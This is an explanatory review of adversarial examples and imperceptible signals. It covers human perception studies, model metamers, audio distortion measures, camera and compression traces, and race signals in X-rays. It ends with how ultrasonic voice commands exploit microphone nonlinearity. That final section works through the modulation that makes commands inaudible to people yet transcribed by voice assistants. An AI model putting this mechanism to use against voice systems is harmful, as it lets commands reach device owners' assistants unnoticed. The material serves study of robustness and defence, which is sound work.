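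The evidence that superposition causes adversarial examples is much weaker for image networks than for toy models. Gorton and Lewis think superposition might be the primary cause, whereas Stevinson and colleagues claim only that it can be a cause. Li and Li's theory supports the more cautious view. They assume that all features are at right angles to each other, so the features don't interfere, and standard training still produces a vulnerable network.

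### What the developer has failed to see

Suppose a network labels a slightly altered photograph of a cat as a dog, and its developer cannot explain why. If the cause is an adversarial bug, it is an accidental flaw in that network's particular weights. The developer might find it by retraining the network from a different starting point and comparing the two versions, but not by studying photographs of cats and dogs.

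If the cause is a non-robust feature, the developer has missed a fact about the photographs. The network has learned a pattern that distinguishes cats from dogs in this collection, and a second network would probably learn it too. If the pattern is entangled with a visible feature, the developer may have seen it, perhaps as part of a nose, without realising that the network was using that part alone.

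If Li and Li are right, the developer has also missed a bias in the training procedure toward non-robust features. Nobody chose this bias, and the developer couldn't detect it from the training loss or the accuracy on ordinary photographs, because a network that used robust features would do just as well on both.

If superposition were the cause, the developer would face a different problem. In the example with two internal values, a complete and correct list of the network's features would be "cat, dog, foliage". That list would not explain why a little foliage made the network mistake a cat for a dog, because the mistake comes from the angles between the directions that represent the three features.

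## How much of these signals people can perceive

Researchers usually call a perturbation imperceptible because its norm is small. But what people see also depends on who is looking, for how long and on what screen, which the norm doesn't reflect. Only experiments with people can establish whether they perceive a perturbation, and the results often differ from what one would expect from the norm.

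### What a norm leaves out

If every pixel value in a photograph of a clear sky rises by eight steps out of 255, the sky becomes slightly lighter, and few people would notice without the original beside it. If the values instead rise by eight steps in the white squares of a chessboard pattern and fall by eight in the black ones, many people would probably see the squares. Both perturbations have the same L-infinity and L2 norms.

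Some perturbations are too small for any viewer to see. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, discuss a famous perturbation that makes a network label a panda as a gibbon. In many versions, the change is smaller than one brightness step, so a monitor displays the same picture with or without it. People's failure to see the change is therefore not evidence about how they recognise animals.

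Unlike a norm that weights every pixel equally, the eye sees sharply only near the centre of gaze, so a viewer can miss fine detail at the edge of a picture that would be obvious in the middle.

### Measuring perception with forced choices

If an experimenter asks "Do you see a difference?", the answer depends on the viewer's caution as well as on their eyesight. A forced-choice test avoids this by making everyone pick one of several options, even if they feel they are guessing. With two options, pure guessing gives a score of 50%. If the signal decides the answer in a share p of the trials and the viewer guesses in the rest, the expected score is

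p + (1 – p)/2

A score of 75% then means that the signal determined half of the answers, and a score of 52% means it determined only 4%. Someone who guesses 100 times will typically score about five points above or below 50%, so 100 answers are too few to distinguish a score of 52% from guessing. With 10,000 answers, the typical error falls to half a point.

The question viewers are asked determines what the test measures. "Which picture has someone altered?" tests whether they notice a change. "Which of these two omelettes looks more like a cat?" tests whether the change biases their judgement. "Which label did the network give?" tests whether they can tell how the change affects the network's label. A viewer can show one of these effects without another. For example, they may notice grain in a photograph without being swayed by it, or lean towards "cat" without being able to say why.

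### Bias after a brief glimpse

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether adversarial perturbations bias people's choices when they have very little time to look. The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashing high-contrast patterns, and chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The researchers computed each perturbation on ten networks at once, because perturbations that fool many networks transfer better. They also put a blurring step in front of each network to imitate the eye's loss of sharpness away from the centre of gaze. They chose an L-infinity budget of 32/255, large enough for people to notice the perturbations.

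Any noise can make a briefly seen picture harder to recognise, so as a control the researchers also added the same perturbations upside down, which preserved their size but broke their alignment with the picture. People made more mistakes when the perturbations were the right way up. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report what appears to be the same experiment, with matching participant numbers. They put the increase in the error rate at four to nine percentage points. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.66, meaning the average difference was about two-thirds of the standard deviation of the scores.

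A further test, with a budget of 40/255, let participants choose only between two wrong labels. For example, they might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". Participants picked the label the perturbation favoured more than half the time in all three groups of pictures (pets, dangerous animals and vegetables). This is better evidence of bias than the extra mistakes, because simply degrading a picture of an aeroplane would give people no reason to prefer "dog" to "cat".

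The extra mistakes may have another cause, since Veerabadran and colleagues accept that the large perturbations may have hidden some of the details that distinguish cats from dogs. When they gave 50 people unlimited time for the cat-and-dog task, the error rate was 13.5% with the perturbations and 8.9% when the perturbations were flipped. Elsayed and colleagues did not claim to fool people who have unlimited time.

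### Bias with unlimited viewing

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested much smaller perturbations, with L-infinity budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps out of 255. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a named class. Both versions showed the same object, so participants could not choose between them based on the object alone. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for how far the share of choices matching the networks' predictions exceeded 50%, across all four budgets.

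| The two versions of the photograph | Participants | Choices above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like to networks, and the same cat made less cat-like | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Another object perturbed towards one wrong class, and the same object perturbed towards a different wrong class | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

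Each design has a weakness. In the first, a perturbation might make a cat look more cat-like simply by sharpening the picture. In the second, people might choose the more distorted version, although in a separate control, perceived distortion did not explain their choices. The third design addresses both problems, because people gave different answers about the same pair depending on which class they were asked about. But the question is strange, and participants may have interpreted it in different ways.

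Even the smallest budget, two steps, produced a reliable bias in all three experiments, with a Cohen's d of 0.18 to 0.20. In the third experiment, people chose the predicted version 52% of the time at that budget, while a network not used to compute the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. Corrected for guessing, these rates imply that the perturbation determined about 4% of people's answers and 71% of the network's.

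Despite the bias, people could still usually tell what the object was. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed participants single perturbed pictures and asked what they were, the participants made few mistakes, even at a perturbation budget of 16/255.

People may have been influenced partly by faint outlines. In another experiment, 396 people compared perturbations from a convolutional network with those from a self-attention network, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. They preferred the self-attention network's perturbations (d = 0.91), which contained more edges. But within individual pairs, the correlation between edge strength and preference was only 0.16, so edges explain at most a small part of the choices.

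### Guessing the network's label

Zhou and Firestone tested whether people can work out how a network labels an adversarial image. They recruited 1,800 people for eight experiments, with 200 in each of the first seven and 400 in the last. In most of the experiments, participants heard that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and had to guess those answers. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", which are abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects.

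In the first experiment, participants chose between the network's label and a random one, and picked the network's label 74% of the time. For all eight experiments, the researchers reported how many participants did better than chance and on how many images participants did better than chance.

| Pictures and task | Participants above chance | Images above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, network's label or a random one | 98% | 94% |
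| Fooling images, network's first or second choice | 91% | 71% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels | 88% | 79% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 81% |
| Patterns like television static, matched to labels | 81% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits with altered pixels | 89% | 73% |
| Photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner | 87% | 100% |
| Computer-rendered objects with adversarial textures | 83% | 78% |

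These percentages don't measure how strong the agreement was, because someone who agreed with the network slightly more often than chance counts as much as someone who nearly always agreed. In a two-choice test, almost half of people guessing at random would also score above chance.

In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) argue that the agreement is weak and varies greatly between people and images. A participant who has to choose between "bagel" and "pinwheel" for a golden blob can pick "bagel" because of the blob's colour. When the researchers controlled for such cues, the choice of images and the labels on offer, agreement fell almost to chance. Zhou and Firestone had anticipated part of this objection. In their second experiment, participants chose between the network's top two labels for an image, such as "bagel" and "pretzel",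 which colour alone would rarely separate. Participants still agreed with the network, but on fewer images.

Nearly all of these pictures contain changes that people can easily see, so the dispute has limited bearing on imperceptible signals. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the perturbed panda. They conjecture only that visible adversarial noise will tend to look like its target class if it transfers between accurate networks. Dujmović and colleagues provide evidence against this conjecture, because people in their study seldom agreed with a label that several networks had confidently given the same picture.

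Zhou and Firestone also distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A classifier can't express this difference because it has to choose a label from its list. A forced-choice test puts people in the same position, which makes the comparison fair but also means they can guess the correct label without recognizing the object.

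### Perturbations that change what people see

These effects came from networks with ordinary training or from a mixture of methods. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, computed perturbations on adversarially trained networks and found a much larger effect. They showed 119 online participants each picture for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose one of nine categories, such as dog, turtle or insect.

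Their largest budget for the main comparisons was an L2 norm of 30. The pictures contained 150,528 values, so spreading that budget evenly would change each value by

30/√150,528 ≈ 0.077

or about 20 brightness steps out of 255. For comparison, the typical L2 distance between two unrelated ImageNet photographs is about 130. The researchers estimated that random perturbations with a norm of up to 30 do not disturb people's recognition of objects.

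Perturbations from a standard network hardly affected people's answers either. But with perturbations from a network adversarially trained with a budget of 3, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original photograph. When the perturbations targeted a particular wrong category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph from the target category, within the same budget, had no such effect. The results changed little across display times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

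The standard and adversarially trained networks had the same design, and their perturbations had the same maximum size, but the perturbations affected people differently. This is the clearest evidence that a perturbation's norm does not measure how much it changes what people perceive. The difference also fits Ilyas and colleagues' account of adversarial training. A network that has stopped depending on non-robust features can be fooled only by changes to robust ones, and people use many of those too.

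It is less clear that Gaziv and colleagues fooled anyone. A network's new label is usually called a mistake because people still give the picture its original label. If most people see a dog in an altered photograph of a turtle, the picture may have become a picture of a dog. Elsayed and colleagues had warned that experiments on people with unlimited time would need a different standard of correctness. Either way, Mądry and colleagues require the correct label to stay the same everywhere within the budget, and this does not hold for pictures of this size at an L2 budget of 30.

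### Sounds and images that a model treats as identical

An adversarial example shows that a network distinguishes two inputs that people treat alike. A network can also fail in the opposite way, by treating two inputs alike when people find them completely different.

A linear classifier shows how both failures can occur. A perturbation in the direction of its weights changes the score quickly. But for a photograph with 3,072 values, there are 3,071 independent directions at right angles to the weights. Changes along these directions don't affect the score, even if they are large enough to make the photograph unrecognisable.

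Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, recorded a deep network's internal values at one stage of processing a natural image or sound. They then altered random noise by gradient descent until it produced almost the same values at that stage. All later stages then matched too, so the network gave the altered noise the same label as the original. They called such an input a model metamer, after metamers, which are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of coloured light.

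If a network ignored only what people ignore, people should be able to name the object in its metamers. In one test, 22 people sorted images for five standard networks into 16 categories, and 21 people did the same for five networks with larger training sets. Their accuracy fell when the metamers matched later stages of the network and was close to chance at the last stages, where many metamers looked like noise. In a test of two speech networks, 20 people tried to identify spoken words from a list of 793, and their accuracy also fell sharply at late stages.

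Networks trained without labels failed in the same way, so supervised learning is not the only cause. Some changes to design or training made metamers easier for people to recognise, but none made them as recognisable as natural images or sounds. Networks with more recognisable metamers were not always more resistant to adversarial perturbations, so fixing one failure may not fix the other. People were more likely to recognise a metamer if other networks could recognise it. This suggests that much of what each network ignores is specific to that network.

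An earlier sign of the same failure came from Ilyas and colleagues' control images, which matched an ordinary network's internal values but mostly looked like unrelated photographs. Feather and colleagues measured directly how little those values constrain what a person sees.

### Distortion measures for sound

Research on adversarial audio often measures a perturbation's size in decibels. Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, describe a common measure that compares the highest peak of the perturbation v with the highest peak of the recording x:

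max 20 log₁₀|vᵢ| – max 20 log₁₀|xᵢ|

Suppose a spoken "yes" peaks at 0.5 and the quiet moments around it peak at 0.002. A perturbation at −32 decibels, which earlier research treated as acceptable, peaks at about 0.0126. That is one-fortieth of the word's peak but six times the background's, so a listener could hear it clearly before and after the word. Signal-to-noise ratio, another common measure, can hide the same problem because it compares average power over the whole recording.

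Vadillo Jueguen and Santana Hermida asked 36 people to judge altered voice commands in *On the human evaluation of universal audio adversarial perturbations* (2022), compared with 18 in their 2020 preprint. They concluded that conventional measures do not reliably track how similar two recordings sound. Vadillo explains in the University of the Basque Country's *Seeking a way of preventing audio models for AI machine learning* (2021) that a measure can class a perturbation as undetectable when listeners can hear it.

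The researchers propose an alternative to the conventional distortion measure that accounts for where in a recording people most easily notice a perturbation. Their demonstration page, *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*, gives four examples that score –25, –30, –32 and –35 decibels on the conventional measure. On the proposed measure, they score –9, –13, –7 and –8 respectively. The –35 example is therefore more distorted than the –30 example by the proposed measure, although its conventional score is lower.

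These results apply to universal perturbations, which have to be louder because each one alters the label of many different recordings of the same command. The researchers chose them because perturbations made for a single recording were "undoubtedly imperceptible" in their preliminary tests. Some audio perturbations are inaudible, but decibel scores don't reliably identify them.

People can sometimes hear perturbations even when researchers design them around the limits of human hearing. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) describes perturbations meant to survive playback in a room while being masked by louder sounds in the speech. Listeners who compared them with clean recordings picked out the original 89% of the time, against 97% for versions without masking. After correction for guessing, the 89% figure implies that listeners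 detected the masked perturbations in about 78% of trials.

People can hear a change without understanding it. Vadillo and Santana review two experiments in which other researchers hid voice commands in songs. Many listeners noticed an odd noise, but hardly any heard speech.

*Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) describes a listening test in which at least five volunteers rated each of 18,000 pairs of original and perturbed music clips. People also judged which of two perturbed versions sounded closer to the original, in 45,000 comparisons. The researchers checked existing similarity measures against the ratings, concluded that music needs a measure that matches human hearing better, and trained a model for that purpose.

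### How far human and machine sensitivity overlap

How much an image perturbation affects people depends heavily on how researchers compute it. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations computed with a standard network had almost no effect, whereas Veerabadran and colleagues measured a reliable bias in people's choices with changes of only two brightness steps. Their tests also differed in sensitivity. Gaziv and colleagues asked people to name the object, so a weak influence had to outweigh a clearly visible animal to change the answer. Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to choose between two pictures of the same object, so the perturbation was the main difference between them.

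*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* leaves open whether people miss such patterns because of limited acuity or because they cannot grasp them. The small bias helps answer this question. If a two-step perturbation shifts people's choices in the direction that networks predict, their visual systems must register some of it, so limited acuity cannot explain everything that people fail to report. It may still explain much of the difference between 52% and 85.3%.

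Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the shared bias to complex statistical regularities in natural images that affect both people and networks. They suggest several reasons why people are much more resistant, including richer visual experience, a sense of three-dimensional structure and the many feedback connections in the visual cortex. Their experiments do not show which of these reasons are correct.

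These experiments also do not show that people respond to non-robust features. The perturbations came from groups of networks and contained some visible structure, such as edges, so the part that influenced people could consist of weak robust features. A better test would remove the parts of each perturbation that an adversarially trained network responds to and check whether the remainder still biased people's choices.

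## Imperceptible signals in ordinary data

Veerabadran and colleagues showed people perturbations that a computer had calculated. But even unaltered photographs and medical scans contain signals that people miss, and networks use some of them. Some come from the scene or the patient, and others from the lens, the file format or the way a technician took an X-ray.

### Spatial frequency

An image is a grid of numbers, but it can also be described as a sum of striped wave patterns of different widths and directions. The Fourier transform calculates how strong each pattern is, and the inverse transform turns those strengths back into pixels. A pattern's spatial frequency is the number of times it repeats across the image. Low frequencies make up broad areas of light and shade, while high frequencies make up fine texture and sharp edges.

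A row of pixels with the values 104, 96, 104, 96 is the sum of a constant 100, the lowest possible frequency, and a ripple of +4, –4, +4, –4, the highest. A low-pass filter keeps only the constant, so the row becomes plain grey. A high-pass filter keeps only the ripple, which would look blank on most screens, although a network can process it as easily as any other numbers. A small perturbation of eight brightness steps per pixel turns the row into 96, 104, 96, 104, so a feature that measured the ripple would change sign.

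Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split each CIFAR-10 photograph into two images, one containing every wave pattern below a chosen frequency and the other containing the rest. They show eight test photographs that a ResNet-18 labeled correctly in the original and high-frequency versions but incorrectly in the low-frequency version. People can barely see the high-frequency version, while the low-frequency version looks almost the same as the original. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often the network labels images this way.

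Wang and colleagues point out that such a network cannot be both accurate and robust on these photographs. Removing the high frequencies is a perturbation, so if it changes a correct prediction, the network is not robust under any perturbation budget large enough to allow it.

They also trained networks on only one of the two versions and tested them on ordinary photographs. Networks trained on low frequencies reached 61.7% to 77.1% accuracy, depending on where the split was. Those trained on high frequencies reached only 9.2% to 20.0%, where guessing gives 10%. The test photographs also contained low frequencies, which these networks had never seen in training, so their low accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that high frequencies contain little useful information.

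Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, avoided this mismatch by applying the same filter in training and testing. On ImageNet, where guessing gives 0.1% accuracy, their networks were more than 30% accurate on photographs that a low-pass filter had reduced to blobs of colour. With a severe high-pass filter, they were about 50% accurate, using patterns too faint to see until the images were rescaled. A network trained and tested on unfiltered images was 76.2% accurate. The high frequencies therefore contain a lot of information about the objects. The experiment does not show how much an ordinary network depends on them, because a network trained on filtered images has nothing else to use.

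Yin and colleagues give two reasons to think that non-robust features include more than high-frequency ones. First, when they added single wave patterns to photographs, a normally trained network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. An attacker could therefore find errors without using fine detail, so JPEG compression, which discards much of that detail, is a poor defence. Second, adversarial training moved the network towards low frequencies but did not make it more robust to everything. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy with speckle noise rose from 70.4% to 81.8%, but accuracy with simulated fog, which mostly changes low frequencies, fell from 90.0% to 72.6%.

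*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) found that the dataset, training method and architecture affect which frequencies a model is most sensitive to.

### Colour fringes that reveal position

Fine patterns can also come from the camera. Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) discovered this by accident in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*. They wanted a network to learn about objects without labels, so they gave it two square patches from the same photograph and trained it to predict which of eight positions around the first patch the second came from. A network that has learned what a cat looks like can predict that the ear goes above the eye.

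To rule out easier solutions, the researchers left a gap between the patches so that the network could not match up their edges, and randomly shifted each patch by up to seven pixels. The network still sometimes treated patches as similar because they came from the same part of the frame, regardless of what they showed.

The cause was chromatic aberration. A lens bends different colours by slightly different amounts, and in some cameras the green channel of the image is slightly smaller than the red and blue channels. This leaves thin green and magenta fringes that vary with position in the frame. A network that can detect the fringes can determine where each patch was, and therefore the patches' relative position, without recognising anything in them.

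To confirm this, Doersch and colleagues trained a network to predict a patch's absolute position. For the 10% of images on which it did best, the typical error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. They then removed the green–magenta component from every pixel. For example, a slightly green pixel with red, green and blue values of 100, 130 and 100 becomes grey, with all three values at 110. The change was almost unnoticeable, but the error rose to 0.321. This rise is better evidence that the network was using the fringes than the comparison with guessing, which includes only the images on which the network did best.

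People miss the fringes partly because their eyes are poor at fine colour detail. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) uses this by blurring the colour in the training images but leaving the brightness sharp. This removes cues about the lens while preserving most of what people see.

### Camera and processing traces in modern encoders

Doersch and colleagues' network had to predict position in the frame, so information about the lens was useful for its task. Networks also record such details when their training task doesn't call for them. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 visual encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, for other programs to use. The encoders included CLIP, which was trained to match images with their captions.

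Ramos and colleagues processed photographs in different ways, such as saving them with one of six JPEG settings, and trained a linear classifier to identify the setting from the image's embedding alone. The classifier did best on embeddings from encoders trained on images and captions. With the best of these encoders, it was more than 80% accurate for JPEG compression (17% by chance) and for sharpening and resizing (33% by chance). The researchers describe many of these changes as imperceptible, but they do not report a test with viewers, and their strongest sharpening would probably be visible.

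Identifying the camera is harder to test, because people photograph different things with different cameras. If most photographs of birds come from one manufacturer, a classifier can guess the manufacturer by recognising birds. The researchers therefore covered the central 95% of each image and made sure that no photographer appeared in both the training and the test set. Even so, for every encoder trained on images and captions, the classifier picked the right manufacturer out of nine more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. For some of these encoders, it was right more than 30% of the time.

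A trace in the embedding may not affect what a system does with it, so Ramos and colleagues also measured object recognition. They labelled each test photograph using the ten training photographs with the most similar embeddings. Accuracy fell sharply for the more sensitive encoders when training photographs of the correct class had a different JPEG setting from the test photograph and those of all other classes had the same setting. The nearest neighbours were often photographs of other objects that shared the test photograph's JPEG setting.

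This arrangement is artificial because the researchers had to prepare a separate training set for each test photograph. When they assigned the settings at random, accuracy was usually only slightly below normal. The encoders therefore respond to compression, but the response makes a large difference only when compression correlates with the class.

A second test used real cameras. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used one photograph to search for the other. Some encoders ranked the correct match first almost every time when the other photographs in the collection came from a different type of camera than the search image. When they came from the same type, the success rate could drop below 85%. In those failures, the encoder ranked a different scene from the same type of camera above the correct match.

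Networks trained without labels or captions had the weakest traces. Their developers usually alter the colours and sharpness of training images at random, which makes such details useless for the task. Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model with and without these alterations. The alterations greatly reduced the processing traces and had a smaller, less consistent effect on camera traces. They cannot be the whole explanation, because SigLIP, another model trained on images and captions, retains less information about JPEG compression even though it was trained without heavy alterations.

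### Race in medical images

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found a surprising signal of this kind by training ordinary image networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They treat race as a social and political category, not a biological one. Radiologists generally believe that nobody can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, though this belief doesn't come from a forced-choice test.

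The study measures accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC. If a model scores how likely each patient is to be Black, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen Black patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who is not Black. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The lower half of the table shows how well other models predicted race from facts about the patient instead of the image.

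| What the model received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from the dataset used for training | 0.97–0.99 |
| Chest X-rays from a different dataset | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT scans from the dataset used for training | 0.96 |
| Chest CT scans from a different dataset | 0.87–0.90 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |
| Body-mass index only | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses only | 0.52–0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
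| Age, sex, disease and build combined | 0.64–0.65 |

None of these facts comes close to explaining the results for chest X-rays. Bone density was another possible explanation, because it differs on average between groups. Gichoya and colleagues capped the brightness of the X-rays at 60% to remove information about dense bone, and the AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95. The AUC was also about 0.95 among patients with no disease finding. However, when they trained a model on data in which every group had the same distribution of diseases, the AUC was only 0.75. Disease may therefore contribute more than the diagnoses alone suggest, although balancing the data may also have left fewer images for training.

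These tests rule out the proxies only in the form that doctors recorded. An X-ray shows how severe a disease is and where it is, which a yes-or-no diagnosis leaves out. A network could combine many such details that no database contains.

### What survives heavy filtering

Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find the signal by removing information from the images. Models trained and tested on low-pass filtered X-rays did well until the images were obviously blurred. Those trained on high-pass filtered X-rays did well even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. The AUC was above 0.95 for images of 160 × 160 pixels and still better than guessing at 4 × 4.

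In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) divided each X-ray into nine squares to locate the signal. Removing any one square left an AUC of 0.90 or 0.91 for telling White patients from others. Training on a single square gave an AUC of 0.81 to 0.88 for each of the six upper squares, but only 0.60 for the bottom centre square. The signal is therefore spread over most of the image.

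The paper also explains that only some of the tests involved retraining, which affects what they prove. For the filters, the reduced resolutions and the squares, the researchers trained a new model on each altered set of images. If the new model succeeds, the altered images still contain information about race, but it may find that information in a different pattern from the one the original model used. For noise and blur, the researchers altered only the test images. The AUC fell to 0.74–0.80 with noise and 0.64–0.72 with blur. The trained model therefore depended heavily on detail that blurring removes, though another model could have learned to do without it.

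So the information about race in X-rays is more robust than any one model's ability to use it. Each image seems to contain many overlapping patterns that indicate race, and removing some leaves others for a new model to learn. Even the original model could still use part of the signal after visible noise was added.

This shows that a signal people cannot perceive is not necessarily fragile. It does not quite prove robustness in the formal sense, because the tests used random noise rather than worst-case perturbations. But the formal definition allows a feature to be both robust and imperceptible. Suppose that scans of one group are on average 40 brightness steps lighter than scans of another, and that viewers see the lighter grey without knowing that it indicates anything. A perturbation of eight steps could not reverse that difference.

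### What the signal may be

The distribution of brightness in an X-ray and the way the image was taken may partly explain how models can identify a patient's race from it. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reviews research on this signal. Burns and colleagues (2023) found that a model could identify race from a histogram of grey levels alone. A histogram records how many pixels have each brightness but not where they are, so shuffling the X-ray's pixels would not change it. Lotter (2024) found that technical details, such as the position from which the technician took the X-ray, contributed a great deal to the signal.

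*RadDiff* (2026), which describes a method for putting the differences between two sets of scans into words, also attributes race prediction largely to non-biological confounders. However, the classifier may not have used the differences that the method finds. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of heart ultrasound videos, models predicted age and sex well at other hospitals, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. The paper concludes that the models were probably predicting race through known confounders.

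Gichoya and colleagues had argued against explanations based on local habits, because their models worked across hospitals and also when all the images came from one machine. But if many hospitals tend to X-ray patients of different groups in different positions or circumstances, a model that learned this pattern at one hospital would also work at others. The single-machine result rules out differences in equipment but not in how staff used it. The cause remains unsettled and may differ between types of scan.

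Diagnostic models do not necessarily rely on the signal. Banerjee and colleagues replaced the last layer of a network trained to detect disease and trained only the new layer to predict race, which gave an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. Sutariya and Petersen obtained 0.64 in a similar test. Their network was trained only on frontal X-rays, with one image per patient and random alterations to the images. Cropping the X-rays to the lungs reduced the race AUC on a second hospital's images from 0.62 to 0.59 and hardly affected diagnosis.

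According to Sutariya and Petersen, Glocker and colleagues (2023) found about as much racial information in diagnostic networks as in a network trained on everyday photographs, which suggests that the diagnostic networks had learned little or no shortcut based on race. However, MIT News (2024) reports that the models that predicted demographics best also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups. This correlation suggests, but does not prove, that the models used demographic shortcuts, because a model could have both properties without one causing the other.

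### Non-robust, imperceptible and spurious features

"Non-robust", "imperceptible" and "spurious" describe different things, though the words often appear together. Non-robust features, such as the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues' networks learned from relabelled photographs, fail under small perturbations. People miss imperceptible features, such as the high-frequency patterns that Yin and colleagues had to rescale to make them visible.

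A feature is spurious if it predicts the label only because of how someone collected the data. *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a review of bias in medical AI, describes models that seemed to detect pneumonia or COVID-19 but had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. If one hospital treats more pneumonia patients than another, recognising the hospital helps a model predict pneumonia in X-rays from those two hospitals, but not in X-rays from a hospital that wasn't in the training data.

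A useful feature can have any combination of these properties, although researchers have observed some combinations and not others.

| Robust? | Can people perceive it? | Spurious? | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Shape of a cat's ears | Everyday case |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Large hospital marker in the corner of an X-ray | Hypothetical |
| Probably | No | No | Race signal in X-rays, if it comes from patients' bodies | Gichoya and colleagues; cause disputed |
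| Probably | No | Yes | Race signal in X-rays, if it comes from how staff took them | Sutariya and Petersen; cause disputed |
| No | Yes | No | Faint but visible stripes that identify a species of fish | Hypothetical |
| No | Yes | Yes | Faint but legible watermark on the photographs of one class | Hypothetical |
| No | No | Probably not | Patterns that also predict labels in newly collected photographs | Ilyas and colleagues |
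| No | No | Yes | Compression trace that goes together with one class | Ramos and colleagues, who paired them artificially |

The last row assumes a budget large enough to cover saving the file again with different settings.

Each property also needs its own test. An adversarial attack can show that a feature is non-robust, but it would not reveal that a large hospital marker is spurious, because it would leave the marker in place. A forced-choice experiment shows whether people perceive a feature, but not whether the feature will still predict the label next year. Data from a new hospital can expose a spurious feature, but only if that hospital has different practices. The race signal passed that test, but it may still come from the way staff take X-rays.

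## Inaudible voice commands

When a voice command is sent to a phone on ultrasound, the phone's microphone turns it into ordinary speech, which the learned model then transcribes correctly. A network that predicts a patient's race from an X-ray, by contrast, has learned to use a pattern that radiologists miss. Other attacks on voice systems use sounds in the audible range and do exploit the learned model, so a remedy for ultrasound attacks often has no effect on these, and vice versa.

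### How a microphone makes ultrasound audible to a machine

In an ideal microphone, the voltage would be exactly proportional to the sound pressure, so a tone would produce a voltage of the same frequency and no other. Real microphones deviate slightly from this. Zhang and colleagues, who developed DolphinAttack, describe the deviation with a squared term:

output = A·s + B·s²

Here s is the incoming sound, and A and B are constants. Song and Mittal (2017) explain in *Inaudible Voice Commands* that the first term dominates at normal volumes and that the others have an effect only when the sound is strong.

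An ultrasonic command consists of a steady tone, called the carrier, whose strength rises and falls with the waveform of the spoken words. AM radio uses the same technique. If m is the waveform and ω sets the carrier's frequency, the transmitted sound is

s = (1 + m) cos(ωt)

Squaring it gives two parts:

s² = ½(1 + m)² + ½(1 + m)² cos(2ωt)

The second part lies around twice the carrier's frequency, far above the range of hearing. The first part no longer contains the carrier, and it expands to

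½(1 + m)² = ½ + m + ½m²

The middle term, m, is the spoken command, back at its original frequencies. The ½ is a constant voltage that carries no sound, and ½m² is distortion.

Suppose the command is a single 400 Hz tone with a depth of 0.5, so that m = 0.5 cos(2π·400t), and the carrier is at 30 kHz. The transmitted sound consists of the carrier, with a strength of 1, and two side tones at 29,600 and 30,400 Hz, each with a strength of 0.25. All three are above 20 kHz, so a person nearby hears nothing. In the squared term, m gives a 400 Hz tone with a strength of 0.5, and ½m² gives an 800 Hz tone with a strength of 0.0625, one eighth as strong. The constant B scales both. Apart from the constant voltage, the rest of the output lies near 30 or 60 kHz.

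The frequencies of the two audible tones are differences between the transmitted frequencies. The carrier is 400 Hz from each side tone, and the side tones are 800 Hz apart. Similarly, Song and Mittal point out that a microphone that picks up tones of 25 and 30 kHz will record a 5 kHz tone.

The low-pass filter meant to keep ultrasound out of the recording acts only after the frequencies have mixed in the microphone and amplifier. It removes the components near 30 and 60 kHz, as intended, but lets the 400 Hz tone through like any other audible sound.

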